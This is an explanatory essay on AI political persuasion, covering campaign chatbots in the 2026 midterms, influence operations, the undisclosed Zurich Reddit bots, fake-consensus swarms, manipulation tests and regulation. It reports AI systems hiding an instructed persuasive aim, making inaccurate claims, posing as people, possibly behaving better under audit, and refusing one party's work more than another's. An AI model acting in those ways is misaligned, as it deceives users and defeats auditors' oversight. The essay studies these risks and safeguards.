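Most campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI for office work, although chatbots much like those in the persuasion experiments were available. In a survey of campaign professionals by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87% used AI at least several times a week. The most common uses included research, news monitoring and drafting, and only 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican consultants testing adverts on simulated voters, which is quicker and cheaper than polling real ones, though simulated audiences have misled researchers before.

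Candidates had tried public chatbots in the previous election too. According to the Social Science Research Council, three presidential campaigns, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, offered voters a chatbot version of the candidate. A candidate in Pennsylvania used an AI system to call people. All four candidates lost, although they received plenty of press attention.

### Chatbots that text voters

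In 2026, campaigns usually started AI conversations with voters by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, advises campaigns to keep the opening short and end it with a question. Its co-founder told Deseret News (2026) that its chatbots learn from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, and that voters can text the same number again at any time until the election. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by the summer of 2026.

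Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was one customer for this kind of service. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" but decided that a chatbot could help more voters feel heard. These chatbots also record what voters care about, which a campaign can use even if the conversations change nobody's mind.

Few voters reply. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that one campaign got responses from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. Subtext, a texting company, advertises a 2% response rate for a campaign that sent nearly 71,000 messages. Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every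 hundred texts. Both claims could be true if Vector texts the same voters repeatedly, or if many replies are requests to stop.

### From 100,000 texts to changed votes

If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot raised its candidate's share by about 2 percentage points. If the campaign's conversations worked as well, they would change about 34 votes.

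The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The 5-point effect is roughly what a single chatbot might have achieved in the Canadian experiment, where chatbots arguing for opposing sides produced differences of 8 to 10 points.

| Assumptions | Conversations | Effect on vote choice | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply, but only the 15% who stay for an hour are open to persuasion | 255 | 2 points | 5 |
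| 1.7% reply, and all of them have a full conversation | 1,700 | 2 points | 34 |
| The same, with a less familiar candidate | 1,700 | 5 points | 85 |
| 10% reply, with a less familiar candidate | 10,000 | 5 points | 500 |

Even in the last row, which combines the top of a vendor's range with a large effect, only one vote changes for every 200 people texted. The estimates in all four rows depend on the conversation happening just before the election, since most of the effect fades within weeks, and on the people who reply resembling paid participants. A campaign's own supporters may be more likely to reply, and their votes don't need changing.

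A plain reminder may achieve more. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, tested a single text, with no conversation, asking inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of those who received the text updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who didn't receive it, a difference of about 1,000 registrations per 100,000 voters. Not everyone who updates a registration goes on to vote.

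### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues calculated how much a campaign would spend per persuaded voter with chatbots and with adverts. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading them.

For adverts, they started with a survey experiment in which a video raised support for cheaper college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points immediately and 5 points a month later. They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect like this would survive outside a survey, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduced 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand views, each viewer costs 5 cents, so the cost per persuaded voter is:

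$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If the conversations have the same 5-point effect as in the survey, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part brought this down to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, brought it down to $48.

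The comparison assumes that only 1% of the advert's effect survives but all of the chatbot's does, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 14% of the advert's effect survived, which was the experts' median guess, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Even if the chatbot kept its full effect, adverts would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once slightly more than 2% of their effect survived.

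The discount should be smaller for chatbots than for adverts, because someone who types a reply is paying attention. Chatbots have also become more persuasive since that study. But people recruited through Facebook and Instagram may be harder to persuade than paid survey-takers, as Chen and colleagues also thought after reading the transcripts. The finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends mostly on the choice of discount. Both sets of figures also concern support for a policy, and changing someone's vote for a well-known candidate would cost far more.

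The advert offering $1 appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, just under 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Voters answer campaign texts at a similar rate. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million Americans, half the adult population, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people if the response rate held at that scale. Recruiting through Prolific costs less per person, but the platform has only about 110,000 active US users, enough to persuade 5,500.

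### $187 million of AI-made adverts

Campaigns spent far more on promoting adverts made with AI's help in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. By September 2026, researchers had found at least 164 of these adverts, backed by just under $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The researchers looked for press reports, AI disclaimers and artificial-looking images, so they must have missed many. The total had reached $187 million by the election, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

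This total covers the cost of showing the adverts, and campaigns would presumably have spent most of it on ordinary adverts otherwise. We can learn little from it about the kind of persuasion in the chatbot experiments, because an advert can't answer a viewer's objections, even when it's made with AI. AI makes adverts cheaper and quicker to produce, and it can also produce deepfakes, which show real people appearing to say or do things they never did.

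James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). His victory shows that the deepfakes did not defeat him, but they might have reduced his margin or even helped him. In a study by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, adding an AI disclaimer to a video made voters trust it significantly less, and some of the videos were real. However, more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*), so most viewers would have seen no such warning.

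### Can polling errors reveal persuasion?

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments, and the midterms are his main example. Campaigns admitted that their AI-made adverts had not worked very well, and hardly anyone answered the text messages. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-made adverts, lost badly. He finds the polling evidence most compelling. If AI messages had changed minds, he reasons, there should have been a late swing towards the party that sent most of them, which the polls would have partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

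This is the weakest step in his argument. A poll misses only persuasion that happens after it, and campaigns had spent more than 40% of the $187 million by early September. If an advert persuaded someone in July to vote Republican, an accurate October poll would count that person as a Republican voter, so the advert would not cause a polling error.

Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Supporters of one party may be less willing to answer, or pollsters may misjudge who will turn out. Suppose these problems alone would have made the polls underestimate Democrats by 4.5 points, but late AI adverts moved the result half a point towards the Republicans. The polls would then have underestimated Democrats by four points, as they actually did. Nobody knows what the error would have been without the adverts, so its direction can't show whether they worked.

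A comparison between races would be somewhat better. Researchers could check whether Republicans did better relative to their polls where AI adverts were most common. But campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, and those races differ from others in many ways.

A late ten-point shift towards the Republicans, like the largest effects in the election experiments, would be very hard to reconcile with the polls' four-point error in the other direction. Tadepalli's conclusion is therefore safe for effects that large. For smaller effects, the response rates are much better evidence, because they show directly how few conversations took place.

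### Influence operations

Campaigns that text voters usually have to identify themselves, while covert operations pose as ordinary people or independent news sites. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups that used ChatGPT for such operations, many linked to Russia, China or Iran. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised in 2020.

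| Level | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | Reaches other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading |
| 3 | Spreads on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people promote it |
| 6 | Provokes a government response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

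Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Many of the operators replied to their own posts because nobody else did. AI made it easy for them to produce text, but they still lacked an audience.

Later cases are more varied. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used its models to write Spanish articles criticising the US, and that mainstream Latin American newspapers had published them, some as sponsored content. Publication put the articles in front of real readers, but it doesn't show that anyone believed them. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested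 that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

That case illustrates a limit of such reports. A company sees only the work that passes through its own models, and an operator can run an open model on private computers instead. The reports also cover only operations that investigators caught, which may be the clumsier ones. The reports are therefore good evidence that many operations fail, but not that all do.

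Domestic operators use similar methods. Tadepalli describes an investigation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, into hundreds of fake accounts posing as independent people. The accounts opposed US export controls on AI chips and argued that Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slogan from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind about chip exports. He is probably right about individual readers, but the people running such accounts may have other aims.

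### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known test of disguised AI among real users. It took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Over several months from late 2024, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people, and collected more than 100 deltas.

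Some replies were generic. Others were tailored to the user by a second model, which read their posting history and guessed details such as age, gender and political views. A third type imitated the style of comments that had previously earned deltas. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personalised replies earned them only slightly more often than generic ones (18% against 17%), which is similar to what larger experiments on personal information found. The draft also reports that no user raised a suspicion that the comments came from AI.

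These results are hard to interpret. The researchers did not randomly assign users to human or AI replies, so the two may have appeared under different kinds of posts. People on this forum also ask strangers to change their minds, which makes it one of the easiest places on the internet to persuade people. A delta may mean that a user accepted one good point without switching sides. The experiment does show that AI accounts can pass as people for months and get serious replies, at least on a forum where arguing with strangers is normal.

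The users had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and told users in April 2025. Some of the accounts were presented as those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who replied to the supposed survivor may have offered sympathy or shared a similar experience without knowing that they were writing to an AI.

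The researchers replied that people had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, that disclosure would have ruined the test, and that society needed to know what malicious operators could do. The moderators answered that others had studied the same question without deceiving anyone. OpenAI, for example, had used its models to write replies to old posts from the forum, then shown the replies to evaluators elsewhere. But those evaluators could only judge how persuasive the replies seemed. Paid volunteers who agree to a conversation give better evidence, although they know they are in a study.

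The need for secrecy may justify withholding a study's exact purpose from people who have agreed to take part, but it is a weaker reason for enrolling people without their consent, especially when the researchers also invented traumatic experiences. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers decided not to publish, so the results never went through peer review.

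Disguising a chatbot as a person may also do little to make its arguments more persuasive. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that claimed to be a person moved opinions as far as one that said it was an AI (a difference of 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03). Disguise probably helps operators mainly by letting them reach people, since a forum that bans AI would remove a labelled bot and a voter might not answer one.

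### Faking a consensus

Fake accounts could also influence people without winning arguments. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe groups of AI-run accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts would coordinate with each other, join real communities, and adjust their posts to what gets a response. Older bots tended to repeat the same text, which made them easy to spot. The AI-run accounts could express the same view of a new tax in different words, while disagreeing on other subjects such as football.

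For example, 40 people might discuss the tax in a local forum, 30 against it and 10 for it. If an operator adds 40 accounts that all support it, a visitor sees 50 of 80 participants in favour, or 63% instead of 25%, although no real person has changed their mind. Some opponents may go quiet because they feel outnumbered, which would make the false majority look larger. A councillor or journalist who reads the forum to find out what residents think may also draw the wrong conclusion.

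People respond to what they think others believe, as the early experiments on group discussion suggested. If the chip-export accounts were meant to convince officials or their staff that the public opposed export controls, they could have succeeded without persuading the public. Tadepalli's question of whether anyone changed their mind after reading a post may therefore be the wrong test.

The argument is a forecast, however, with little evidence that a swarm has shifted opinion anywhere. The operations in OpenAI's first report replied to their own posts to look popular, and still reached almost nobody. A false majority can mislead only people who see it. Small forums may therefore be the easiest targets, because a few dozen accounts can dominate them. On a large platform, an operator needs either far more accounts or a recommendation system that promotes their posts.

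### Writing for the chatbots

Politicians can also try to change what voters find when they ask a chatbot. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes candidates adding question-and-answer pages to their websites and expanding short policy summaries into detailed ones, so that their wording appears in chatbots' answers. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) mentions technologists who monitor what chatbots tell voters.

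A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots described the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. The Republican message combined more energy production with cheaper government. The study advises parties to describe an issue the same way in campaign material, official records and press coverage, because models are then more likely to repeat that description. The chatbots mostly cited news reports, which campaigns can influence but don't control.

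Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money running for governor of California and finished third in the primary, just missing the general election. Stocktonia reports that a case study attributed his loss partly to chatbots' unflattering answers about him. But those answers may have reflected the same coverage that voters were reading. To show that the answers lost him votes, researchers would need to know how many people asked chatbots about him, and how their choices differed from those of similar people who did not.

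This approach avoids the main weakness of the text messages, because the voter starts the conversation and wants the answer. It could have the most influence in contests with dozens of little-known candidates, where a new page competes with less published material. No one has measured its effect on opinion.

### How large an effect would anyone notice?

Failing to find an effect is evidence against it only if a real effect would probably have shown up. A national swing of several points in the last week would have been hard to miss. The effects in the texting example would be too small to see in any election result and hard to detect even in a large experiment.

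Suppose a campaign randomly chooses which voters to text and then learns how everyone voted. In a close race, the number of voters needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly 3.9 divided by the square of the effect.

| Who the campaign randomises | Effect on vote choice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on its list | 1 point | 39,000 |
| Everyone on its list | 0.5 points | 157,000 |
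| Everyone on its list | 0.034 points (34 votes per 100,000) | 34 million |
| Only those who reply | 2 points | 9,800 |

The third row assumes the same persuasive effect as the last, but averages it over everyone contacted, including people who never replied. Detecting it would take more voters than any state has. The study in the last row is feasible, because a company could wait for voters to reply, then randomly give half of them a persuasive chatbot and half one that only answers factual questions. Vector had about enough conversations in the first part of 2026 for such a study. But votes are secret, so the company would have to survey people afterwards, and many would not respond. Turnout and registration are easier to study because US states keep public records of both. Sweeney and Visnaw could detect a one-point difference by using these records.

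Covert operations are harder to test because nobody outside the platforms knows which users saw the fake accounts. Platforms could estimate the effect of the accounts they catch by comparing users who saw many of the posts with similar users who saw few. A swarm of fake accounts might first change what users think most other people believe, so asking only about users' own opinions could miss its effect. Election polls rarely ask what people think others believe.

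## What counts as manipulation, and which safeguards work?

A chatbot can change a voter's mind by manipulating them or by giving them a good reason. Safeguards need a way to distinguish the two that doesn't depend on whether people like the result.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's ability to decide for themselves, so the process does some harm even if the result is good. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, for example if someone follows sensible advice about feeding a child without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

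Many conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

### Four tests

The simplest test for manipulation is whether a message deceives, as an invented crime figure does. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure need not involve any falsehood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes them among the tactics commonly called manipulative.

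A broader test is whether the influence bypassed the person's judgement. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, which probably don't work as well as people imagine. If any appeal to emotion bypasses judgement, graphic warnings about smoking would count as manipulation. Some philosophers prefer a middle position, in which manipulation makes people respond less well to the reasons they have.

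Under other definitions, influence is manipulative if either the influence itself or the aim behind it is hidden. These definitions cover an adviser who secretly earns a commission, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose aim is obvious. With AI, it can also be unclear whose aim matters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, but researchers don't agree on how to check this. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour from its training data without anyone intending it.

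Laws on manipulation tend to focus on harm, but Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can bypass deliberation and still do good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly because changing a default takes effort. Harm is even harder to judge in politics, where supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage, for instance, will disagree about whether a voter is worse off for coming to support it.

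### Three chatbots

The four tests give different answers for three kinds of chatbot that appear in the persuasion research.

| Chatbot | Deception | Bypassing judgement | Hidden intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth, but only one side of it | No false statements, but perhaps a false impression | Partly, since users can't weigh what they never hear | Only if users think it is neutral | Depends on the decision |
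| Makes many claims, some of them false | Yes, unless deception must be deliberate | Probably, since few people can check 20 claims in ten minutes | No, if it says that it is arguing for a side | More likely, since people may act on false information |
| Hides its aim | Yes, about its purpose, even if every fact is true | Partly, since users don't know to be on their guard | Yes | Little, if opinions barely change |

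A chatbot that says only true things but gives one side is the hardest case to judge. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines a similar case between two people. Anna wants to convince Bob of her pro-choice position on abortion, and she deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Anna says nothing false and sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that this is still manipulation, because Bob would want to know those facts and her method depends on his not realising what she is doing.

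Presenting a one-sided case isn't manipulation if Bob has good reason to expect one. People don't expect a politician to volunteer the other side's best argument. By this reasoning, a candidate's official chatbot can argue for the candidate, but a general assistant that gave the same answer would be manipulating people who took it for a neutral adviser. Breakey accepts lack of time as an excuse for leaving things out, though this excuse is weaker in a long conversation.

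In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, 30% of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. If deception requires an intention to mislead, those chatbots might not count as deceptive, because most were instructed to persuade, not to lie. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, misrepresenting information is enough. That seems the better rule for software, since a model's intentions are hard to establish and the listener ends up misinformed either way.

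Harm alone is a poor test of manipulation, as Velez and colleagues' stealth assistant shows. The assistant hid its aim from users but barely changed their opinions. If only results counted, secretly instructing a chatbot to lobby its users would be acceptable whenever the lobbying had little effect.

Researchers can measure manipulative tactics separately from their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In some conversations about public policy, finance or health, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour.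 A company that measures only these changes could therefore miss a good deal of manipulation.

### Labelling messages as AI-made

Labels that tell people who or what wrote a message don't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy that few people had firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

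The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support differed by 0.1 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. The label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, so the study also gives no evidence that labels make accurate information less persuasive.

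Some earlier studies seemed to find that AI labels reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But that study measured only how persuasive the arguments seemed.

### Warning people before they talk

Warnings about a chatbot's purpose have had much larger effects. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A chatbot then tried to change participants' views on housing or on one of 15 other political questions.

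The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%), or about 2 points out of 100. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference. Their general trust in AI hardly changed.

The true reduction in persuasion could be larger than 48%. The chatbot mostly argued against people's existing views, so some of the change in the control group may have been the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent. The reduction could also be smaller, because people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their minds. Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation, and a warning seen months earlier might have much less effect.

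Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate information. Trust in AI stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring, but someone who trusts AI in general can still dismiss a correct answer about taxes.

The experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics gives more reason for concern. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had some of the 2,144 American participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message also mentioned political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party.

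This warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (interval 16% to 40%). In the control group, 34% of people fully abandoned their belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they were defending their side rather than losing interest. Their general trust in AI fell slightly. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore make supporters less willing to accept the chatbot's corrections, whether or not the accusation is fair.

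A fourth group read an even-handed warning that AI may be biased despite its developers' efforts and should be treated as a helpful tool rather than a final authority. The warning had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not mention parties either, but it did say that a model might have motives to persuade, which may explain the different results. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research suggesting that people resist chatbots less than human sources because they think chatbots are less biased and less intent on persuading them. But the two warning experiments also used different topics and measured opinions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

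Longer lessons may help too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that an exercise of about 15 minutes, in which people play the part of a language model in training, made them less likely to be persuaded by AI in several realistic scenarios. Participants also learned more about AI, but those who knew more were no better at resisting persuasion, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

### Training for accuracy

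A developer could train a model to argue only with accurate claims. For example, a reward model that scores replies for persuasiveness could also subtract points for each false statement. Such training should protect people from false claims without making them doubt true ones, which is an advantage over warnings. There is little direct evidence on how well it would work.

Training chatbots to be accurate would probably not make them much less persuasive, because their persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on false claims. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT was told to stay truthful, and without a warning it still reduced people's agreement with their misconception by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Accuracy training would also not stop a chatbot from selecting only the true facts that suit its case.

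A simpler option is to instruct a model not to manipulate users. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend trying this because it takes few resources, but warn that such instructions are fragile.

### What audits can catch

Independent audits might deter companies from slanting their chatbots, or expose those that do, but there is little evidence that they change companies' behaviour. They also don't protect a user during a conversation. Audits don't directly weaken accurate information, but an auditor who rewarded equal space for both sides could push companies to present weak evidence as if it were strong.

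An auditor could easily encounter some kinds of manipulation without recognising them. Velez and colleagues' stealth assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, so an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). But a sentence or two about a basic income in an answer about jobs would not look suspicious unless the auditor could compare it with the same assistant's answers without the stealth instruction. A company could also show the argument only to certain users, or only in the week before an election.

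Publishing a chatbot's system prompt, as xAI promised to do for Grok, would expose a crude instruction but not a bias that the model learned in training. Tests could also miss that bias if the model behaves better when it detects them. Auditors can't save much effort by having one AI try to persuade another, because *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that such tests may overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

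### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually. The European Commission's guidelines set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
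2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot takes advantage of users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. If that could be expected to give some of them heart attacks, the ban would apply even though the company meant to improve their health.

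The fourth condition leaves most political persuasion outside the ban. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and mention wider harm to society only as a possible addition to these, so it is doubtful that a changed vote would count. The stealth assistant would probably fall outside the ban under the third condition too, because the guidelines exclude minor influence. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, as they would in a close referendum.

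The guidelines are stricter in some respects. They draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision, so a truthful but one-sided chatbot is not automatically safe. They excuse some accidental falsehoods, but may not excuse them in a system intended for use in elections. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

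Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. A chatbot can follow these rules and still hide its political aim. Gallegos and colleagues' results also suggest that a label alone won't make people much harder to persuade.

Akbulut and colleagues say that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. They argue that developers should look for manipulative tactics as well, because developers can measure tactics before releasing a model, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do.

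### The US order and companies' own rules

The US approach focuses on political slant. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that companies would have to measure political bias in the models they sell to the government.

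The order governs what agencies buy, so it does not stop companies from slanting chatbots for the public, although they may prefer to build one model for both markets. The order also doesn't settle what counts as neutral, a question on which audits of slant differ.

AI companies set their own limits on political use, and these vary. In August 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. But a written policy doesn't show what a model will do. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, commercial models argued for their assigned side almost every time. Companies can also change their policies at any time without outside approval.

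### Who decides what a model will argue for?

If a few companies decide what widely used models will argue for, they gain some control over which causes get help, through refusals as well as slanted answers. A model that refuses to write campaign emails for one party more often than for the other helps the other party, whatever the reason for the refusals. One OpenAI model showed this pattern in The Stochastic Parrot's small test.

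*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* warns that users might not notice a slant in the answers they get. Carroll and colleagues recommend audits and more democratic control of AI systems, though they are less clear about who would exercise that control.

The opposing worry is that rules against AI persuasion would restrict ordinary politics. Campaigning is largely one-sided argument, and Breakey points out that politicians are expected to advocate for their side. A ban on persuasive AI would affect a tenants' group writing a petition, or a little-known candidate who can't afford canvassers. A well-funded operator could avoid a company's restrictions by running an open model on its own computers.

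Rules against lying and hiding an aim would restrict less speech than rules against persuasion. A party's chatbot could still argue forcefully for the party, provided that it disclosed whom it represented. A general-purpose assistant would have to tell users if someone had instructed it to promote a policy. This would address covert promotion, but enforcing it would require access to companies' instructions and training, and a government with that access might be tempted to decide which views count as biased.

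Competition could limit the power of any one company or government. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* suggests that showing users a variety of chatbot personas might give them more control over how they form their beliefs. But there has been little research on this, and people might just choose the persona that agrees with them.
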